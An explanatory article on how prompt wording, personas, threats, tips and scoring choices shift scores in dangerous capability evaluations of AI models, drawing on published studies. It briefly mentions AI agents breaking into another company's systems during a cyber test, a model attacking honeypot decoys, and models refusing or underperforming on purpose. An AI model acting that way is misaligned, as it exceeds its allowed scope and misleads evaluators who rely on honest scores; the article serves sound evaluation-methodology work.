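# How prompting folklore affects dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

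## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and where does the prompt enter it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and governments and specialist firms run their own. Most of the models are large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue or answer a prompt, which is the text a user types in. Testers have to write prompts too, and changing the prompt can change the score even when the model stays the same.

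Advice on prompting has circulated since 2020, at first mainly on blogs and social media. Examples include telling the model that it is an expert, asking it to take a deep breath, and promising it a tip. Folk prompting lore is advice of this kind, which users and testers pass on because it seemed to work, without a controlled test or a known mechanism. Some of it may well be right. Bad advice wastes a minute or two of a chatbot user's time, but it may lead a tester to report that a model cannot do something it can do, and a company may release the model based on that report.

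### What the tests cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, lists three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, gives a similar list in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

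Cyber tests can resemble real cyberattacks fairly closely. AISI sets up many of them as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. Software can score the result without human judgment.

Evaluators can't safely test whether a model would help someone release a real pathogen, so biology evaluations use substitute tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model launched that September, describes one such test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question gives a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. To test AI research skills, OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, which had taken experienced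 researchers hours or days to fix.

### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical, in words. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.

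No single test measures the capability that sentence describes. OpenAI therefore sets an indicative threshold for each test, which is a score that would suggest the model has reached the level. It often bases the threshold on human experts' scores. On the virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31% because a score of about that would put a person in the top fifth. Astra scored 55.78%. On 108 questions about faulty lab protocols, it scored 41.36%, below the expert threshold of 54%. Staff then weigh the results together. By OpenAI's count, the model exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and the company treated it as High as a precaution.

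These evaluations affect real decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also stopped part of its training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping the training, the Critical threshold and an incident in which AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its protections, and it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to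 a small group of testers at first.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once went further by promising to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. Policies of this type have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

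### Ability and tendency

These evaluations measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do in ordinary use. One can increase while the other decreases. OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, very hard hacking tasks in an environment with honeypots, which are decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But Astra is much better at hacking. In a separate test against 22 software targets, it broke ten and Sol broke one.

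How much a tester may intervene depends on whether the test measures a model's tendency or its ability. Someone studying tendency has to leave the model more or less alone, because an instruction to attack would produce the behavior under study. In a test of ability, the tester may instruct, coach and even retrain the model, since a malicious user would supply the bad intention anyway.

### The layers of a test setup

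A test question usually reaches a model with other text around it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe most prompting strategies as templates, pre-written text into which the tester inserts each question. The tester chooses how the template states the task, how much background it gives and how it describes success. Because the template is reused for every question, a clumsy sentence in it is repeated throughout the test.

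The tester may add a persona prompt, which assigns the model a role, such as "you are a world-class physicist". The tester also chooses how many worked examples to show before the real problem, and which ones. For the answer format, the main choice is between a list of options and a free answer. OpenAI changed those 108 protocol questions from multiple choice to short written answers, which made the test harder and more realistic.

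Many tests now go well beyond question and answer and run the model as an agent. The software that makes this possible is called a scaffold, or harness, and it gives the model tools, memory, a loop of actions and standing instructions. The tester chooses the scaffold and what the model can reach through it, such as a command line, a debugger or the internet. When OpenAI's security experts tested Astra's ability to attack a well-protected web browser, they used the company's standard coding harness, with web access and up to 64 subagents working under the main agent. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If the experts had stopped the test after a day, they would have recorded a failure.

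Testers often limit such work with a token budget, the amount of text they allow the model for a task. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

They also choose how many attempts the model gets, and how to count them. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a certain task on any one try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is then

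1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, the chance of at least one success is 20% for a single attempt and about 67% for five. The security firm Irregular counted successes both ways when it tested Astra on ten long hacking challenges before the model's release. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The count of nine matters more if an attacker can retry freely, and the 59% matters more if one failed attempt would expose them.

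Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, is the deepest intervention because it changes the model itself. The tester decides whether to fine-tune and on which examples. The tester can also choose a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI used one in several of its biology tests for the Critical level.

Elicitation means using any of these methods to get a trained model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as "part science, part craft" and cites research estimating that it improves performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. AISI found that current methods are inconsistent and hard to transfer between models or tasks. Testers can therefore easily come to rely on folklore, because someone short of time will reuse whatever phrase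 or role seemed to help last time, perhaps on a different model.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it would have got with better elicitation. Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little elicitation, so that the score understates what the model can do.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A model that retrieves the flag has shown that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound on the model's capabilities. They argue that current evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, which would show that the model can do no more.

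Even a success needs checking, because the model may have succeeded at something other than the intended task. In one OpenAI test, Astra received a description of a known software flaw and failed to build an attack on it. It then broke in using a different known flaw that it recalled, which is weaker evidence of skill with unfamiliar flaws. Testers can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

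A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because many causes produce the same score of zero. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have misread a vague instruction, hit a bug in one of its tools, or run out of tokens a few steps before finishing. Or it may have refused the request or underperformed on purpose.

Users of GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, ran into this problem almost at once. People posted examples of things the model could not do, and Gwern Branwen, a writer who was testing it on poetry and parody, kept finding that it could do them with a better prompt. His resulting maxim was "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", where sampling means having the model produce text. The maxim spread quickly. A user of the forum MetaFilter quoted it on July 18, 2020, in the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*.

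Gwern argued that the question was "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works", and compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to score well by accident but can easily fail from fear or boredom, and Gwern thought a psychologist who reported such a failure as meaningful would be guilty of malpractice. On a benchmark of word meanings, GPT-3 scored below chance in OpenAI's paper, and better prompting raised its score above 70%.

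Taken literally, that standard can never establish that a model lacks a capability, because no finite list of failed prompts rules out one that would work. A single working prompt is enough to show that the model has it. It is harder to say whether a long and competent search could still justify some confidence that the capability is absent, and safety decisions depend on this. OpenAI writes that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", and that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. Yet when Astra fell below the threshold on all four of its biology tests for the Critical level, OpenAI treated those lower bounds as an upper bound and concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards in biology.

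### Two setups, two verdicts

For example, a company might test a model on ten hacking tasks and require stronger safeguards before release if the model solves four or more.

One team gives the model a plain instruction, a command line, a small token budget and one attempt per task. The model solves 2 of 10 tasks. The team reports a result below the threshold, so the company prepares to release the model with ordinary safeguards. A second team tests the same model on the same tasks, but adds a debugger and a file for notes, raises the token budget, and rewrites the instruction so that the model checks its work before it stops. The model solves 5 of 10, and the company has to delay the release.

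The model was the same in both runs. The first team's score was sound as a lower bound, since the model could solve at least two tasks, but it was a mistake to read it as an upper bound. The elicitation gap in that score is at least three tasks, and it could be larger, because a third team might get the model to solve seven. If the five successes are genuine, no later failure can put the model back under the threshold. If the second team had reached only three, the verdict would have stayed "below" and remained open to revision.

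The second setup is relevant even if the company fears an amateur with a chat window, because amateurs can download a good scaffold once someone publishes it. AISI lists the release of new agent frameworks among its reasons for testing a model again. It also recommends that prompts imitate an inexperienced user when that is the attacker in question, which is a reason to use the first team's plain prompt. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse in general, evaluators have to be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do.

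A threshold of four tasks means little unless the company also states the setup it assumed when it chose four. In one actual test, whether Astra passed the threshold depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. The test had 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and the threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63.33% when OpenAI counted its refusals as wrong and 90% when OpenAI counted them as right.

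## Do magic phrases, threats and expert personas make a model more capable?

Trials that researchers ran between 2022 and 2026 suggest that magic phrases, threats and expert personas mostly don't make a model more capable. One phrase, "Let's think step by step", raised arithmetic scores by a huge margin in 2022. Threats, tips, emotional appeals and expert roles have a much weaker record. Some of them still shifted a particular model's score by nine or ten points, which matters to safety testers because they are always testing a particular model.

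### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the model got 17.7% right when asked for the answer straight away. It got 78.7% right when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and then asked for the final number. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM model improved by similar amounts.

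They also tried rival phrases on MultiArith, some of them deliberately useless.

| Words at the start of the model's answer | Correct on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% |
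| No phrase | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3% |

The phrases that helped all encouraged the model to write out its working. The others, including the only actual magic word on the list, barely changed the score or lowered it. Wording still affected how much a phrase helped, as "Let's think" alone scored 21 points lower than the full sentence.

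Writing out the working before answering probably helps a language model because it allows more computation. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it can do very little for the whole problem. Writing out the working gives each step its own computation and lets later steps use the results of earlier ones.

Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. The phrase helped little on one-step arithmetic problems, and it lowered the score on a set of common-sense questions from 68.8% to 64.6%. On MultiArith, the model scored 33.8% when given eight examples with only the answers, and 93.0% when given eight that included the working.

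Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning unprompted before they answer, so they already do what a step-by-step prompt tells them to do. The second Prompting Science report, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes the shrinking value of step-by-step prompts for these models.

### "Take a deep breath"

This one came from a computer search described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). One language model wrote instructions, another used them to solve GSM8K problems, and software scored each instruction. The writing model then received the earlier instructions with their scores and tried to write better ones. Evaluators can use this kind of search as a testing method, which a later section covers.

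PaLM 2-L, a Google model, scored 34.0% with no instruction, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with the best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

The mention of a deep breath probably had little effect on the score. When a different model wrote the instructions, the search produced "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%, a difference of about four problems out of the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set. Both instructions tell the model to take the problem in parts.

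The exact words did matter for PaLM 2-L, in ways that were hard to predict. A longer version of the step-by-step sentence, proposed by another team, scored only 58.8%. The model had been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions, so it relied on the wording to determine what sort of text should come next. That probably made it more sensitive to phrasing than the chatbots people later tried the advice on. Yang and colleagues noted that the best prompt format can depend on the model and the task, but the folk version of their finding left out this caveat.

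### Emotional appeals

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew on psychology to write eleven sentences that might motivate a person, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to ordinary prompts. They tested six models on 45 tasks. Their paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, reports relative improvements of 8% on a set of fairly simple tasks and 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a much harder collection.

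The paper reports an 8% relative gain on the simple tasks from adding an emotional sentence to the prompt, but the researchers chose the best of eleven sentences for each task after seeing the scores. The six models averaged 51.65% with the original prompts and 51.98% with an emotional sentence added, averaged across all eleven. Using only the best sentence for each task raises that average to 55.24%. The 8% is the average of the six models' relative gains with those best sentences. The same calculation using all eleven sentences gives 0.6%.

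Picking the best of eleven sentences will raise a score even if the sentences do nothing. If the eleven scores on a task vary only by chance, the highest will be about 1.6 standard deviations above their average. A standard deviation of only two percentage points would therefore account for the whole gap between 51.98% and 55.24%. That much variation is quite plausible, because several of the models ran at settings that make their answers partly random.

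The 115% gain is also smaller than it sounds. On the BIG-Bench scale, random guessing scores 0 and human experts score 100. The six models averaged 10.16 with the original prompts and 10.61 with the emotional ones. Relative gains get very large when the starting score is close to zero. Meta's Llama 2 rose from 0.06 to 1.56, 26 times its original score but still barely better than guessing.

The study also found some better evidence that emotional prompts help. When the prompts included five worked examples, adding emotional phrases raised the average score on the simple tasks from 47.97% to 50.02%. When 106 people judged open-ended answers by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, they rated the answers to emotional prompts 10.9% higher on average. Emotional prompts may improve how an answer reads more than whether it is right.

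Emotional prompts seem to affect newer models less. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short emotional sentence before each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 scored 95.00% without one and between 94.62% and 95.12% with one, depending on the emotion. None of the four models lost as much as two points on that test. A score of 95% leaves little room for improvement, so a small benefit might not show up on GSM8K, but scores on medical exam questions hardly changed either. Strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference. Emotion had larger effects on questions about social situations, where the same emotion helped one model and hurt another.

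Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, and its choices did better than a fixed emotion, so they don't conclude that emotion is pure noise. But to train the network, they first had to run every training question under all six emotions and check the answers. A tester with that much labelled data could use it in many other ways.

### Tips and threats

The advice to offer a tip goes back to a late 2023 experiment described in eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023). A user named Vogel asked ChatGPT for code and added a refusal to tip, an offer of $20 or an offer of $200, repeating each request five times. The answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 offer, 6% longer with $20 and 2% shorter with no tip. These results only concern length, and longer code can easily be worse.

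Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on the *All-In* podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and mentioned physical violence as an example, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. According to MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened*, the remark came out of a conversation about getting an AI model to work out death rates in Formula One racing.

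In August 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested threats and offers of payment in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, the third Prompting Science report. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash from Google. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. From MMLU-Pro, they took 100 engineering questions with ten options each.

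Each model answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions:

- an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed
- "This is very important to my career!"
- a threat to kick a puppy
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report the model to HR
- a $1,000 tip
- a trillion-dollar tip
- a long story in which the model is an expert who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment and will earn $1 billion for a good job

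On average, the additions made no meaningful difference. That result counts as evidence because the trial was large, with 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA. One of the few significant results on GPQA was for the career sentence on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which differed from the plain prompt by 4.0 points (95% interval 1.4 to 6.5). The trial would probably have detected any effect much larger than that.

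### How many of the exceptions are luck?

Testing eight prompt additions on five models gives 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. If the additions had no effect, about two of the 40 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro.

If the comparisons were independent, luck alone would produce five or more about one time in twenty, and ten or more about once in 50,000. They aren't independent, because all eight additions are compared with the same plain-prompt score. If that score happens to be low, all eight look better. Even so, luck alone seems unlikely to explain ten.

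The two Gemini models produced 14 of the 15 significant differences, though they account for only 32 of the 80 comparisons. The three OpenAI models produced one significant difference in the other 48 comparisons, where chance alone would give two or three. So there is no sign that tips or threats affected the OpenAI models, and fairly good evidence that some of the additions affected the Gemini models.

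The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA, because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a low score with this cause would not reflect the model's ability.

The one large gain came from the cancer story, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by close to ten points. It is hard to tell which part of the prompt caused this, since it contains a sick mother, a dead predecessor who failed to check their work, a billion dollars and the words "You are an expert at academic questions". The persona experiments discussed below give a reason to suspect the expert wording.

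### Swings on single questions

Scores on individual questions changed much more than the averages did. Meincke and colleagues report improvements of up to 36 points on a GPQA question and drops of up to 35 points on an MMLU-Pro question. They describe these effects as significant but impossible to predict. These changes don't necessarily mean that each hard question has a right phrase that a tester could find.

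Chance can do a lot with 25 trials, however. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly, whichever prompt it gets. The difference between its scores under two prompts then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/25 + p(1 − p)/25)

This is about 0.14, or 14 percentage points, when p = 0.5, and about 8 points for a question the model gets right 90% of the time.

If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, an improvement of 36 points is about two and a half standard deviations, and luck alone would produce one roughly once in 130 comparisons. If 50 of the 198 GPQA questions are close to coin flips for a given model, testing eight prompt additions gives 400 comparisons, and about three of them should show an improvement that big by luck. The most extreme swings are therefore about what we would expect if the additions did nothing.

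This holds if each swing comes from one model under one prompt. If the swings were averages over all five models, the standard deviation would shrink to about 6 points and a 36-point swing would almost certainly be real. Either way, a tester can check by running the winning combinations again, because those that won by luck will fall back towards the original score.

Even a lucky success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. But the prompt's wording may not have caused it. Trying eight prompts 25 times each gives the model 200 attempts, and a plain prompt might have done as well with the same number. The risk is that the tester records the phrase as the cause, tries it only once on the next model, and reports the failure.

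### Expert personas

Role prompts have had more official backing than threats. Google's Vertex AI guide recommends assigning a role, Anthropic's documentation has a template for an expert tax analyst role, and OpenAI's materials suggest "You are a world-class Python developer". A model learns from text by both experts and amateurs, so it is reasonable to think that telling it that it is an expert might steer it towards the experts' text.

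In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families. They used 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. The roles included 112 occupations, and the rest were mostly relationships such as mother or friend. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, scored about 0.4 points higher than roles that didn't.

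They did find that picking the best role for each question in hindsight raises accuracy a good deal, but their methods for predicting that role mostly did little better than choosing at random. The hindsight figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because picking the best of 162 roles for a question is much like giving the model 162 attempts at it. On a question with only a few options, almost any variation in the answers will include the right one.

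Personas do change what a model writes. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On all seven models and all five datasets, the answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases, so personas have a larger effect than rewording alone. However, they didn't raise the total score in the multiple-choice results from Zheng and colleagues.

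In *Playing Pretend*, the fourth Prompting Science report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on six commercial models. They gave each model the 198 GPQA questions and 300 from MMLU-Pro, again 25 times each. They tried personas of experts in eight fields, such as "a world-class expert in Physics", and three with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

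On GPQA, no expert role reliably beat the plain prompt for any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The same was true for five of the six models on MMLU-Pro, where nine of the significant differences were negative. The ignorant roles often lowered scores, and all three did so for o4-mini on GPQA. The model evidently still had the ability but was playing the assigned role, which is close to the deliberate underperformance discussed in a later section.

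The oddest result is that the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). Six models and eleven personas allow up to 66 comparisons on each benchmark. Even if personas had no effect, 66 independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value this low about one time in four, so I would not advise anyone to base a test on this result.

Two features of the experiment weaken its negative result. First, every condition, even the plain prompt, included the benchmark's standard opening, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The expert roles therefore had to improve on a flattering role that was already in place. The study by Zheng and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since their comparison prompt contained only the question. Second, the 95% intervals that Basil and colleagues give for their two largest gains extend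 about six or seven points to either side, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception again. Five expert roles improved its MMLU-Pro score, and the engineering expert added 8.9 points. The cancer story had raised the same model's score by almost ten points on engineering questions from the same benchmark. The simplest explanation is that the story worked because it told the model it was an expert, and the mother's illness was irrelevant. Averaging over models would have hidden this effect. A tester who gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the plain prompt would have recorded a score about nine points too low, enough to change the verdict if the threshold were close. The gain didn't carry over to its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so keeping the expert sentence would not have helped a tester there.

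A badly chosen role can lower a model's score more than a well-chosen one raises it. When given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would limit the score to about 58%. An evaluator who used one cybersecurity persona for a whole set of tests, including the biology ones, could run into this problem.

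### Style and accuracy

Studies of expert personas disagree partly because they measure different things. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six open models on MMLU and MT-Bench, where another language model grades written answers out of ten. The shortest expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. On MT-Bench, expert personas raised grades in five of eight categories, including by 0.60 points in science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 points in coding.

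Hu and colleagues argue that the science persona adds no knowledge but leads the model to write in a more structured format, which the grading model scores higher. In capability tests where a grader marks a long written answer, such as a plan for an experiment, a persona might therefore raise the mark without making the plan more likely to work.

Personas also affected refusals. On one benchmark, a "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests the models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. A tester measuring what a model can do should avoid that role, but a general-purpose system prompt may contain similar language.

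The results were different for two models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, even when it didn't fit the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the added text, which seems to prompt longer reasoning. If they are right, the personas worked the same way as "Let's think step by step", and the job title hardly mattered.

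*Principled Personas* (2025) reports more favourable results for expert roles, which often helped or at least did no harm, though they occasionally lowered performance. Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently made even the largest models perform worse. Lennart Meincke, who worked on both Wharton trials, told Knowledge at Wharton that people once assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today". He still considers them very useful for shaping a response's tone and presentation.

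### Prompts that announce a test

Testers sometimes write prompts that sound like an exam, with a marking scheme and a request to show all work. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared such prompts with casual ones on GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download.

On arithmetic problems, the exam-style prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and the casual ones asked only for the answer. The exam style made the model's reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium reasoning effort and by 12 points at high effort. Each condition had only 50 runs, so 12 points means six more correct answers, a difference chance could easily produce. It is also much smaller than the 61-point gain Kojima and colleagues found in 2022.

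The format of the answers changed much more. With exam-style prompts, the share of responses that gave only the answer dropped by 40 points or more. Software that expects a bare number might mark many responses that include other text wrong. In a code-repair task, however, the exam style at high effort improved the formatting by 26 points but did not improve the repairs.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested incentives by praising caution in one version of the prompt and confident, brief answers in another. At medium effort, accuracy was 62.5% with both versions. At high effort, it was 79.2% with praise for caution and 66.7% with praise for confidence, a difference of three answers out of 24. Praise for confidence also produced eight wrong answers that showed no doubt, compared with four under praise for caution. These numbers are tiny and come from one small model, but they fit the rest of the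 evidence on incentives, which affect how a model answers more than its accuracy.

### From exam questions to agents

The largest of these trials are of limited use to evaluators because they used multiple-choice questions and models that are now out of date. A multiple-choice question takes one response, but a hacking task may take hundreds of actions over many hours, and a sentence in the prompt could affect whether the model checks its work or gives up early. Emotional pressure might matter more in such a task, or it might distract the model for longer.

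Much prompting folklore dates from a time when a prompt's wording could determine whether a model attempted any reasoning. Models now reason by default, so magic phrases add less. But current models may respond to threats and bribes differently from older ones, because they are better at recognising them.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (November 2026) offers some evidence. In its experiments, current models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, acted as audit agents and received messages pressing them to change an accounting estimate. Some messages added an inducement, a hint about the agent's career or employment. Compared with a neutral message of the same length, the inducement made the agents move the estimate less in all twelve settings, and the difference was significant in seven.

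Flattery may explain part of that, because the inducements also praised the agent, and praise alone made agents less likely to yield. But the agents also named a threat more often in all twelve settings, and in eleven they were more likely to escalate the matter. The task measured judgment under pressure, not skill, so it doesn't show whether a threat would help or hurt on a hard technical problem. A tester who tries a threat on a current model should at least read the transcript, since the model may spend part of its effort on the threat, as the Gemini models did with the shutdown email.

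## How far do scores move when only the wording, layout or scoring changes?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that small changes to a prompt that give the model no advice, such as replacing a full stop with a colon, could move a score by dozens of points. Much of that movement probably came from the software that marked the answers, and strong models from 2025 barely react to rewording. But scores still depend a good deal on whether a question is multiple choice, how the tester marks the answer, and how often the model has to be right.

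### Colons, capitals and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of the prompt. A typical layout puts "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" before the space for the reply. They varied the capitalization, the punctuation after each label, the spacing, and the numbering of any options. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread (the best score minus the worst).

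The median spread was 7.5 points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, had a spread of 76 points. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread persisted with larger models, instruction training and extra worked examples.

A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. If one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would reverse the result by at least as much.

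In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on wording. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each task's instructions, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, for about 6.5 million answers. These are some of their most extreme examples.

| Change to the instruction | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop to colon, in a request for a word without a given letter | Nous-Hermes | 4% | 65% |
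| "Excludes" to "lacks", in a similar request | Flan-T5-XL | 19% | 81% |
| The same change | Flan-T5-large | 54% | 12% |
| Comma to colon before the options, in a rhyming question | text-davinci-002 | 8% | 85% |
| Quotation marks added around two words to compare for length | GPT-3.5 | 4% | 70% |

The scores on the letter tasks are all multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet. The jump from 4% to 65% would then mean 16 more correct answers.

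The model behind the 8% rhyming result probably misread the question or gave its answer in a form that the marking software rejected. Ignorance of rhyme can't explain the score, because the question offers two words and guessing would score about 50%. A question such as "Which word is a rhyme for 'night', 'light' or 'table'?" is easy to misread because, with a comma after "night", it could be asking for a new word that rhymes with any of the three. Replacing that comma with a colon rules out this reading.

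### Right answers marked wrong

Testers have often relied on two simple automated scoring methods. In one, software searches the model's reply for an exact string. In the other, software looks up the probability the model gives to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. Sclar and colleagues mostly used probabilities, and found even larger spreads with exact matching. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on two of their three benchmarks.

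Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid marking. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and marked the answers both by the usual rigid method and with a judge, a second language model that decides whether a reply matches the correct answer.

On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2, a small Google model, scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template when its answers were marked by probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points. When the judge marked the answers, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Random guessing on four options gives 25%, so a tester who marked by probabilities and used the lowest-scoring template would have concluded that Gemma-2 knew no school science.

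Marking software can also fix this problem. On a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that simplifies algebra and recognises equivalent expressions, and the scores were about as steady as with an AI judge. Capture-the-flag tests mostly avoid the problem because the flag is a fixed piece of text.

Some of the variation remains even when people do the marking. Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all 12 templates. On the school science benchmark, 86% of questions got the same mark every time, compared with only 52% on GPQA, the PhD-level science benchmark. Rewording therefore changed whether the model was right on about half of the hard questions, though the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Dangerous capability tests tend to use hard tasks, and often only a few of them.

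The wording of the answer options can also change scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that gives each option several paraphrases and scores the option by the paraphrase to which the model assigns the highest probability. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised the scores of four large open models by 5 to 9 points, because it gave the correct answer more chances to be selected.

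### The judge has a prompt as well

The wording of a judge model's instructions can change the marks it gives. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five judge models mark the same answers under five versions of the same instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

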